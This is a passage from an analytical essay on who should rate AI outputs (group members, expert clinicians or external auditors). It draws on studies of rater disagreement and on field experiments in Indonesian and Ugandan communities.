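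The activists had presumably spent a long time arguing about what separates a hateful remark from a merely crude one. Wylie thinks people must do similar work to acquire a standpoint, and that work requires neither a degree nor membership of the group under attack. Still, the classifiers' performance doesn't prove that the activists were right. A classifier learns more easily from labels that follow a consistent standard, and a shared political commitment may be enough to make people's labels consistent.

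### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Psychiatrists with the same training may still have different outlooks. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice examples on which they differed. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, using scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

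The raters agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 over all the ratings and −0.20 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers making clear what a chatbot can't do and when to see a professional. A negative alpha means the raters agreed less than chance would predict. On this quality, psychiatrist A gave an average score of 3.82 and psychiatrist C gave 2.13.

Jafari and colleagues give several reasons to think this was not carelessness. The differences mostly ran in one direction, with A giving the higher score in 52% of comparisons and C in 15%. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 to which A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional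 help.

The experts also differed more broadly in their interviews. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B worried more about replies that were safe but so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues call these coherent clinical philosophies and doubt that more discussion would resolve the differences, because someone would have to give up a defensible view of good care.

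This is convincing for boundaries, although the scale added to the disagreement. A 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis, while a 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral when one is needed. A reply that refers the user to a doctor but doesn't mention that the chatbot is an AI fits neither. If the scale had rated disclaimers and referrals separately, A and C might have agreed about what each reply contained and differed only on how much a missing disclaimer matters.

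The evidence for the broader philosophies is thinner. Only one psychiatrist represents each, so the differences could be personal. Nobody rated a reply twice, so it is unclear how stable the scores are. Jafari and colleagues also seem to have misread one of their scales. They write that C considered the replies more harmful than the others did, and treat this as part of a consistently demanding outlook. But a 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, and C gave the highest scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. C therefore considered the replies safer than the other two raters did, although C was the strictest on empathy and boundaries.

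Low alphas on the harm scales may also make the disagreement look larger than it is. All three psychiatrists gave average severity scores of about 4 or more. When most ratings are alike, a few differences can bring alpha close to 0, as with Meg and Owen.

Even so, the boundaries ratings are a serious problem for an expert gold label. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which on this scale means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist made. If the team takes a majority vote, C will usually be outvoted, because B's average of 3.54 is much closer to A's. If the team can afford only one psychiatrist, the choice between A and C determines whether the chatbot seems to handle boundaries fairly well or to fail almost every time. In each case, the label looks like a measurement of the reply but reflects a decision about whose standard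 to use.

The interviews also weaken the claim that experts can foresee delayed effects, at least in psychiatry. A pointed out that psychiatrists are barely better than chance at predicting suicide, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a similar result. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Psychiatrists know much more than most people about what can go wrong, but they had to rate single replies without knowing who would read them or what the reader would do next.

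### Agreement among the VERA-MH clinicians

Another group of clinicians agreed much more closely. The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. A language model plays the user, and the test grades the conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The grades include "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm".

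*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first attempt, pairs of clinicians grading the same conversation gave different grades 57% of the time. The clinicians had received little training, and the grades were not clearly distinct. The company then rewrote the scoring guide, trained six clinicians and had three of them grade each of 90 new conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement score (alpha) of 0.77 for this second attempt. At least one of the three clinicians dissented on a quarter of the grades. Counted by pairs, as in the first attempt, the clinicians disagreed 229 times out of 1,350, or 17%.

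One likely reason for the improvement is that the clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, which determined the grade, instead of choosing a grade from a general impression. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a later version with up to 35 questions, most of them answered yes or no, and credit this structure with raising agreement. The second group also had more training and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have increased their agreement. Jafari and colleagues kept their own calibration short out of a related concern that experts who discuss examples for long enough may end up reporting the group's view instead of their own.

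The form's writers also settled some disputes before the grading started. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI has committed a minor fault, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A and C disagreed about this issue, but both could have filled in this part of the form identically because the writers had already decided how much a missing reminder matters. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply the standard, not that they would all have chosen it. Spring Health did ask outside clinicians, advocacy groups and people with lived experience to comment on the test.

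A language model can apply the standard too: GPT-4o, using the same form, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority grades. If this result holds for clinicians elsewhere, experts may be needed more for writing the questions and checking a sample of the answers than for grading every conversation.

### Agreement about the worst outputs

Defenders of expert judgement can reply that experts don't need to agree on what makes a good answer. Two dietitians may prefer different meal plans but both reject one that could put a patient in hospital. If experts agree on the worst outputs, developers could at least use their judgements to keep dangerous outputs away from users.

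The psychiatrists' ratings seem to count against this. Their scores typically differed from the three psychiatrists' average by about 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts disagree most where the stakes are highest. But this comparison groups replies by topic, not quality, so it would put an excellent reply to a suicidal person in the same group as a lethal one. The psychiatrists considered most of the replies fairly safe, so there may have been few terrible ones for them to agree or disagree about.

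The VERA-MH grades are a better test because they show which conversations at least one clinician considered dangerous. Most pairs of clinicians agreed. When two disagreed, the most common combination, at 27.5% of disagreements, was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. Even so, the published totals imply that when one clinician saw high potential for harm, a colleague grading the same point also did so at least seven times in ten, and chose "best practice" about one time in ten.

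Some of these extreme splits arise because the form allows a single serious fault to earn the lowest grade, however good the rest of the conversation is. If two clinicians disagree about whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicide, their grades can end up at opposite ends of the scale, even when they have similar opinions of the conversation as a whole.

The grade "high potential for harm" also covers much more than the outputs the defenders have in mind. GPT-4o gave it mostly for omissions, such as failing to ask whether the user was safe or to name a crisis line. It found that the chatbot shared information about possible suicide methods in only two of the 90 conversations. Clinicians might agree on almost all such cases, but two are far too few to tell.

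The data show that clinicians agree fairly well, but not reliably, about serious omissions, and barely test whether they agree about blatantly dangerous replies. The disagreement about omissions matters because experts are supposed to catch such faults on the recipient's behalf. A developer that relies on one clinician to find them will sometimes approve a conversation that another clinician would have rejected.

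## The case for external evaluators

Members and domain experts can both have a stake in the verdict. A member may be lenient toward a chatbot that flatters her community. The six clinicians who graded conversations for VERA-MH all worked for the company that developed it. An external evaluator ideally gains nothing from a good or bad result.

An external evaluator can also apply one standard to every group. Suppose autistic users give a chatbot's career advice an average of 4 out of 5, while deaf users give it a 3. The advice may be worse for deaf users, or they may rate more strictly, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. An auditor who sends the chatbot the same questions and changes only what the user discloses about themselves, as Wohn and colleagues did, gets figures that can be compared across groups.

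Someone also has to consider the effects on people who are neither members nor customers. The neighbours in the border dispute, for instance, don't pay the chatbot's developer or sit on its member panel.

Evaluators of social programmes have argued since the 1990s about how much they need outsiders, and economists have run large field experiments on what communities and outsiders each get right.

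### The dispute over empowerment evaluation

Governments and charities often hire professional evaluators to find out whether a programme, such as drug abuse prevention, works. David Fetterman wanted the people in the programme to do this themselves, an approach he called empowerment evaluation. As president of the American Evaluation Association, he made it the theme of the 1993 conference. Participants set their own goals and judge their own progress. A professional stays on as a coach or "critical friend" who keeps the reasoning rigorous, but the community owns the evaluation. *Assessing Levels of Commitment* makes the practical argument that people are more likely to use findings that are their own.

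Some evaluators feared that Fetterman was giving their profession away. *Celebrating the 21st anniversary of empowerment evaluation with our critical friends* (2017) quotes a speech in which he told them they were right. In *The Debate*, his account of the dispute, he compares evaluation to reading, writing and arithmetic, which everyone should be able to do at a basic level. Professionals would still have higher-level work.

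Daniel Stufflebeam attacked the approach in a 1994 article, calling it "where the future of evaluation should not go" in the title. He and Anthony Shinkfield later listed it among the "pseudo evaluations". Mohaqeqmoein and Fetterman (2008) reject that classification in *Neither too narrow nor too broad* because it excludes useful work.

The most specific objections come from Scriven (2017), in *Empowerment evaluation 21 years later*. He points out that the programme's own staff carry out the evaluation, so they are largely judging their own efforts. They are usually amateurs, often doing their first evaluation. The person guiding them is an enthusiast for the method, who may steer them away from tough checks on bias, such as working with an external team or inviting a hostile review of the evaluation. Scriven thinks these problems severely compromise such evaluations, though they don't ruin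 every one.

Fetterman's side replied in *Celebratory reflections appreciations clarifications and comments* (2017) that people are quite honest in practice, partly because they want their programmes to work and are tired of "broken" environments. This is plausible, but Scriven's objection was about bias, not dishonesty. A teacher who sincerely wants her pupils to read better may still overrate her own lessons.

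Scriven's first objection applies mainly to developers who test their own products. It has less force against member raters, such as autistic people who judge a chatbot's advice, because they didn't build the chatbot. It would apply to them too if they had helped design it. His point about amateurs applies to most member panels, and his point about enthusiasts applies to whoever runs the workshop.

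### Finding poor households in Indonesia

The dispute over empowerment evaluation drew mostly on professional experience. A field experiment can provide better evidence if it measures the truth independently of the judges. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) had such a measure for poverty in *Targeting the Poor*. Working with the Indonesian government, they compared ways of choosing households for a cash payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The experiment covered 640 neighbourhoods with an average of 54 households each.

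In about a third of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, government surveyors went door to door recording 49 facts about each household, such as the type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike. A formula converted these into an estimate of consumption per person, and the households with the lowest estimates received the money.

In another third of the neighbourhoods, residents ranked every household at a meeting. A facilitator showed them two name cards, asked which household was better off, and attached the cards to a string that ran from poorest to best off. He then added the other cards one at a time. The remaining neighbourhoods used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households and surveyors then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

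An independent company had surveyed the consumption of a sample of households beforehand. Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than roughly $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. An error meant leaving out a poor household or paying one that wasn't poor. In the table, the figures for residents and the hybrid are the formula's average plus the estimated effect of switching method.

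| Measure | Formula | Residents | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in each neighbourhood's comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Residents' satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Match with households' consumption (1 = same order) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
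| Match with households' own view of how poor they are | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula was slightly more accurate, though the difference in error rates was marginally significant. Most of that difference came from households near the poverty line, and residents did about as well as the formula at finding the very poor. In simulations of a typical aid programme, the methods did not differ significantly in how much they would reduce poverty. But residents were clearly happier with the lists they had made themselves.

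Favouritism by local leaders towards their friends doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the residents' extra errors. To test for it, the team let only leaders and other prominent people attend half of the ranking meetings. These meetings produced no more errors than the open ones, and when residents did the ranking, leaders and their relatives were less likely to be paid than under the formula. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main explanation either, because residents knew things about their neighbours' consumption that the formula missed.

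Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents judged poverty by more than consumption per person. If two households consumed the same amount per person, residents considered a widow's household poorer than a typical one and a large household better off than a small one, presumably because people who live together share costs. Residents' rankings also matched people's views of their own poverty better than the formula did.

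Part of the "error" is therefore a disagreement about what "poor" means, because the comparison treats the government's definition as correct. The comparison favours the formula, which the government designed to predict consumption, much as Suvarna and colleagues' test favoured models trained on members' labels.

The experiment also supports the argument for a common standard. Residents' rankings identify the poorest household in a neighbourhood but don't show whether it is poorer than a household in the next town. The experiment fixed the number of payments for each neighbourhood in advance, which hid this weakness. Alatas and colleagues calculate that without that limit, the formula would have beaten the residents by 6 percentage points instead of 3. Similarly, members who rate a chatbot can say which of two replies serves them better, but they can't easily tell whether it serves them worse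 than it serves another group.

Residents also got tired. The meetings averaged about 1.7 hours, and the error rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the first household they ranked than for households in the second half. Human raters of AI outputs, whoever they are, may have the same problem, so a team should at least shuffle the order of the items.

Attending the meeting does not explain the residents' satisfaction. They were just as satisfied where only leaders had been invited, even though 18% of households attended there, compared with 48% where everyone was welcome. They may have liked the list itself, or the fact that local people had made it. If this holds for AI, a member panel could earn the trust of members who never sit on it. But the Indonesian residents could read the list on a mosque or food stall and put a complaint in a box beside it, whereas most users never learn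 who rated a chatbot.

### Auditing village roads

Judging who is poor depends partly on values, but whether money is missing is mostly a question of fact. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road with public money, typically spending about $8,800 on construction. Before work began, he arranged for some villages to be told that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. The others had about a 4% chance of an audit.

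Olken also tried to strengthen the villagers' own monitoring. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for their spending. In others, villagers also received anonymous comment forms, and someone summarised the answers at the meeting. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate the materials used, and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

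The audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by around 40%, but neither invitations nor comment forms had a statistically significant effect on missing spending overall.

The villagers did protect their own wages. Invitations cut the missing share of labour costs by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no effect on materials, which cost much more. Villagers seem to have known more about missing materials than about missing wages, so Olken suspects that motive explains the difference. A worker gains directly from recovering his pay, but everyone shares the benefit of better gravel, so each villager can leave the complaining to others.

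Who handed out the comment forms also mattered. Missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools distributed them, although the result isn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It didn't fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads' forms came back with more favourable answers, even though more money was missing in those villages. Olken infers that the heads gave forms to people who already liked the project. A developer that chooses its own member raters could likewise pick people who already like its AI, without lying to anyone.

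The auditors had limits too. They found fault with 90% of the projects, but mostly over procedures and paperwork. Nearly a fifth of the spending was still missing in audited villages. Officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism, though relatives might have been more reliable workers. An AI developer that knows what an auditor measures has a similar incentive to improve only what is measured.

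The audits also relied on villagers to punish wrongdoing. Prosecutions were rare, but the outside auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and the audits had the most effect where the village head would soon face re-election. A confidential report to the village head might have achieved much less.

In a later analysis, *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) find that the invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in those with one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect a credible outsider to do it. If they are right, Olken's overall average understates how much villagers can reduce missing spending on their own, and hiring an auditor could make a community less watchful.

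### Patients and clinics in Uganda

Community monitoring has sometimes worked much better. Björkman and Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) tested it in a randomised experiment on public health clinics in Uganda. Local organisations ran two rounds of village meetings to help residents hold their clinic to account. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinics more closely, fewer young children had died, and infants weighed more.

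*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a larger trial modelled on this one. Its main analysis covers 187 health centres and 7,288 households, and compares centres that received the full programme with centres that received none. The research team made a report card for each centre, showing how patients rated its care and how it compared with the district average. About 100 residents attended a typical meeting to discuss the results. Staff and residents then agreed on what each side would do, and organisers returned every six months to check.

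Raffler and colleagues found that after 20 months, the programme had raised the quality of care by 0.070 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.077, both very small effects. They found no significant effect on children's health, child deaths or use of the clinics. Residents weren't monitoring staff any more closely, so staff had probably responded to the programme itself, not to pressure from patients.

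Raffler and colleagues think the earlier trial succeeded because Ugandan health care was much worse at the time. In their own trial, the programme did affect child deaths in the least developed areas, which had the highest death rates to begin with. That fits their explanation, but a result from part of a sample is weaker evidence than one from the whole trial.

Neither trial included an outside audit, so we can't tell from them whether auditors would have done better. They are more useful as a warning against relying on satisfaction, since patients became slightly happier with their care without any detectable improvement in their children's health.

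### From villages to chatbots

How far these experiments apply to AI depends partly on whether anyone can measure the outcome without asking the judges. Olken could dig up a road to check it. An evaluator of chatbots can check whether a meal plan warns a warfarin user about leafy greens, or whether a history gets the date of a treaty right. But no measurement can settle how cautious advice about going out for drinks should be. Even an evaluator who followed users for a year would have to weigh rest against friendship. That question is closer to the one about poverty, where much of the disagreement came from the choice of definition.

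Olken's Indonesian villagers had known their neighbours for years, while an autistic person rating replies on a survey platform knows little about the other users. Such a rater can easily say whether a reply suits them but will find it hard to judge whether it suits the whole group, so member raters may do worse than the villagers did. They may do better in other respects, because they don't live under the developer's authority and the developer can pay them to check things that don't affect them personally. The villagers' neglect of materials is more relevant to companies that rely on users to report problems, since people will probably report the faults that hurt them and overlook those that hurt everyone a little.

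### Outsiders' norms

Every standard reflects someone's view. The Indonesian formula rated a widow and a married couple as equally poor if their consumption per person was the same, which most of their neighbours would have disputed. Using the same formula in every neighbourhood made the results comparable, but it didn't make that view correct.

An AI evaluator could do the same. If a test rewards advice that encourages young adults to be independent, a chatbot would lose points for suggesting that a 22-year-old discuss a job offer with her parents, although in many communities that is good sense. Outsiders may also report harms that members don't see. An audit like Wohn and colleagues' avoids some of these problems, but only because it doesn't judge whether a change in the advice is a fault.

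Publishing the criteria helps because members can then object to them, but it doesn't give members the power to change anything. On Arnstein's ladder, it is only "informing".

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator can be independent of the group and still depend on the developer. If the developer pays, the evaluator has a stake in the verdict because a favorable one may bring repeat business. This removes the first reason for preferring an outsider. The developer may also decide which version of the system the evaluator tests and whether anyone else sees the results. A member panel with separate funding could be more independent than an auditing firm the developer hired.

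Olken's audits had better safeguards. The auditors came from a government agency, so the villages neither chose nor paid them, and the findings were public. Auditors can still take bribes, and Olken compared their results with his own engineers' results. Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checks had less money missing, so the auditors were at least not completely corrupt. AI evaluators could accept a similar check, with a second team regrading a sample of the outputs. Scriven's call for hostile reviews of evaluations would apply to these evaluators as much as to Fetterman's amateurs.

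### Opening outside evaluation to the public

External evaluators don't have to be professionals. In computer security, a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. AI developers have adopted the practice, with testers trying to get harmful or false output from a model. Some organisers have invited the public to take part.

In August 2023, attendees at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in the United States, tested models from leading developers at an event the White House had announced that May. Through Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge launched in July 2023, members of the public submitted examples of safety failures in image generators. More specialised projects followed in early 2024. In January, the AI Democracy Project brought in experts to test how five models handled election misinformation. In February, an event in the Greenwood district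 of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with trying out uses of AI in important areas of Black life.

Unlike raters, red-teamers choose what to ask, so they can look for harms that a rating scale leaves out. Someone who speaks a dialect at home might ask a question in that dialect that no professional tester would have thought of.

The results are much less useful for comparing groups. Participants search for failures, so the number they find depends on how many people take part, how skilled they are and what they try. Fifty offensive replies about one religion and ten about another might only mean that more people tested the first. To learn how often ordinary users would see such replies, an evaluator still needs a planned sample of questions.

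In public red-teaming, a developer may want examples of failures to fix, while participants may want a say in what counts as a failure and a public answer about what the developer will do. The philosopher John Dewey thought ordinary people didn't need the skill to carry out investigations themselves, as long as they could judge what the findings meant for their common concerns. By that standard, a red-teaming event falls short if the public supplies thousands of prompts but never sees the results, because people help with the investigation but can't judge its findings.

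## How far verdicts change with the rater's identity

The choice of judge matters only if different judges would reach different verdicts. Researchers have tested this mostly on offensive comments, because companies that moderate online discussion have long paid people to label them. The verdicts differ, but often by less than one might expect, and group members are not always stricter than other judges.

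### Three pools rate the same comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Google had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments on news articles. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and the rest neither. Five people from each pool judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

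On average, the rater pools barely differed on toxicity. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's. If LGBTQ raters called half of the comments toxic, the control pool would call about 49% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly. The gaps were wider for threats, which the LGBTQ and African American pools both reported more often than the control pool. But African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to see an insult.

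Pools of raters with similar average ratings can still disagree about particular comments. On a four-point scale, the African American pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least a point on about one comment in eight, and so did the LGBTQ pool's. The control pool's rating was the higher one in about half of these cases. One commenter pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters called this toxic and no control rater did. Another commenter wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called that toxic and no LGBTQ rater did. The control raters may have reacted to the subject, and the LGBTQ raters to what the writer said about it.

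Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they aren't typical. With five raters in a pool, some gaps arise by chance, and it is hard to tell how many without a second control pool. But the recruitment may have made the pools too alike. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions about toxicity correctly, which excludes people whose idea of toxicity differs from the test writer's.

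The team also trained a model on each of the three pools' ratings and tested them on three public datasets. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings was the best at telling toxic comments from harmless ones on two datasets and the worst on the third.

### Missed and amplified harm

Suvarna and colleagues matched raters to posts more closely. In ModelCitizens, three members and three outsiders labeled each post, and the two sets of labels differed on 27.5% of the posts.

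Suvarna and colleagues call it *missed harm* when members find a post toxic and outsiders don't, and *amplified harm* when the reverse happens. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm. This explanation fits much of the pattern, but they did not test it.

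The 27.5% probably overstates how often members and outsiders hold different views, because each side had only three raters. If 60% of each group would call a post toxic, the majority votes of three members and three outsiders would still differ 46% of the time. If 90% of each group would call it toxic, they would differ only 5% of the time. Agreement on the ModelCitizens posts was modest, so many of them were presumably contested, and chance could account for a good part of the 27.5%. Chance doesn't easily explain the direction of the disagreements, though. If the groups had the same views, missed and amplified harm would be about equally common for posts about women and for posts about Asian people.

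When raters saw a post inside an invented conversation, group members and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups. Most of the increase was in missed harm. Perhaps a friendly conversation around a remark reassures outsiders more than it reassures the people the remark is about.

The terms "missed" and "amplified" imply that members are right. If outsiders are right, amplified harm is harm that members have overlooked or grown used to. More neutral labels would be "only members object" and "only outsiders object". Members do have a better claim to be right, since the question was about toxicity to their own group. But three members are not the whole group, and a remark can harm people who take no offence at it. A woman might not mind a joke about women and engineering that still affects whether she gets an interview.

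### Remarks about disability

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), members were clearly the stricter judges. The team collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI models scored the comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. The table gives the average scores from people and four large language models.

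| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments roughly one point higher than non-disabled people did (about half a standard deviation). The two groups agreed almost exactly on the harmless comments.

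The way Phutane and colleagues collected the comments helps explain this result. They took some from posts in which disabled people had called out ableism, and others from first-hand accounts in earlier research. These sources were unlikely to include remarks that outsiders would condemn but disabled people would shrug off, so the study could find many cases of outsiders missing harm but few of them exaggerating it.

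Three widely used moderation tools gave the ableist comments toxicity scores of 3.3 to 4.0, far below the scores from either group of people. The language models, which date from 2024, came closer on average but scored some comments too low and others too high. Disabled raters gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" a toxicity score of 8.4, and Gemini gave it 2.6. When a commenter explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur, disabled raters scored the comment 1.33 for ableism and Claude scored it 6.6. A moderation system that used Claude's scores might have removed a comment defending disabled people.

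Disabled raters' verdicts also vary with where they live. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) recruited 45 disabled people in India and compared their scores for 100 of the comments with those of 130 disabled Americans. On average, Indian raters scored the ableist comments 6.97 for ableism and American raters scored them 6.47. The gap was wider on the harmless comments, at 2.43 against 1.12, so part of the difference may lie in how people use the scale rather than in what offends them. The written explanations also suggest this, since Indian raters gave higher scores yet were more inclined to consider the speaker's intent and to want to educate him.

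### Stereotypes in pictures

Outsiders can also be too ready to accept a portrayal. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, with 15 to 25 raters in each region. The pictures were photographs and images from two generators, showing bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and shopfronts. In one task, a person in each region looked at the same picture and chose the regions where similar objects, and similar backgrounds, could be found.

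People were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs of their own region as representative of it. Results for generated images were mixed overall, but outsiders more often accepted simple cooking pots as typical of Southeast Asia, meat-and-potato meals as typical of Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia. Locals more often accepted items with no distinctive features, such as a plain bag. Outsiders seem to judge by what sets a region apart, and locals by what they see every day.

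The photographs make this better evidence for using members as judges than the toxicity studies. A plain bag photographed in Africa can certainly be found in Africa, so an outsider who leaves Africa out has made a mistake, not just applied a different standard. The evidence about stereotypes in generated images is weaker because it rests mainly on examples and on comments from 23 raters. "Africa" is also a very broad group. A rater in Lagos would count as a local for a street in Cairo but might know it only from pictures.

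Hall and colleagues recommend recruiting both locals and outsiders. If outsiders find an image typical and locals don't, the image may well be a stereotype, and a panel of only one group would miss that disagreement.

### Anger in a dialect

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied how people and models read emotion in tweets from Los Angeles. Half of the 875 tweets were rich in features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Three of the 12 raters were African Americans who spoke the dialect, and the other nine did not speak it. Four of the 12 also co-wrote the paper. A question about a tweet's emotion is more likely to have a right answer than one about its offensiveness, because the writer meant something by the tweet. "You're a fool" can be an insult or friendly banter, and someone fluent in the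 dialect is more likely to know which.

Members reported more of every emotion in these tweets than outsiders did, including anger, except that outsiders saw more disgust in the tweets rich in dialect. The result for anger may seem surprising, because white Americans often misread Black people's expressions as anger, according to research that Dorn and colleagues cite.

If the members' labels are correct, the AI models detected anger too often. Among tweets that members labeled as free of anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, reported anger in 25% of those with little dialect and 60% of those with a lot. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but was 2.8 times as likely to make it on tweets with a lot of dialect as on those with little. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in tweets with a lot of dialect. Swearing may be part of the reason, because labels from models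 and outsiders tracked profanity more closely than members' labels did.

Some of the difference could come from errors in the labels. Only one or two members rated each dialect-rich tweet, while the other tweets had more than three raters on average. Labels from so few people contain more mistakes, and each mistake can make a correct model look wrong. The study also defined members as people who were both African American and fluent in the dialect, so it can't show whether a fluent outsider would read the tweets just as well.

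### Training on one group's ratings

Small differences between raters would matter less if they disappeared when developers trained models on the ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether they disappear. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

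Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on the toxicity ratings. The percentages come from a regression on an ordered scale, so they appear to describe odds rather than scores, which makes the differences smaller than they sound. If half of women would agree that a reply is toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men would agree. If half of white participants would call a reply emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants would.

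Ali and colleagues then trained seven fairly small language models on one group's ratings at a time, and the differences between raters carried over to the models. Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberals or white participants scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservatives or Black participants, respectively.

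The result for emotional awareness seems odd, since Black participants and conservatives had given the higher ratings for it. One possible explanation is that when raters are satisfied with most replies, training on their ratings changes a model less. The test may also explain it. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies, and the team found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts. If Black participants recognise emotional awareness where GPT-4o-mini and the experts don't, the test would give a model a lower score for learning what they like.

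The team also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only the replies on which all raters agreed by 0.039. Keeping every rating therefore reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did.

Part of this advantage probably comes from having more data. Raters disagreed at least slightly about roughly 85% of the replies, so requiring full agreement discards most of the data. But averaging and majority vote both produce one label for each reply, and averaging still worked much better, which supports the view that minority ratings contain useful information. This doesn't show that the minority got the replies it wanted, because the team measured toxicity and not whether each group was satisfied.

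### From the group to the person

All of these comparisons are between groups, so they don't show how any particular rater will judge. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average must be true of each person in it. For example, even if white raters are on average more likely than others to label African American Vernacular English as toxic, a particular white rater may not be.

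Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, measured how much knowing a person's group helps predict their ratings. Using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people in the United States, they built a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they built versions with people shuffled between the groups at random.

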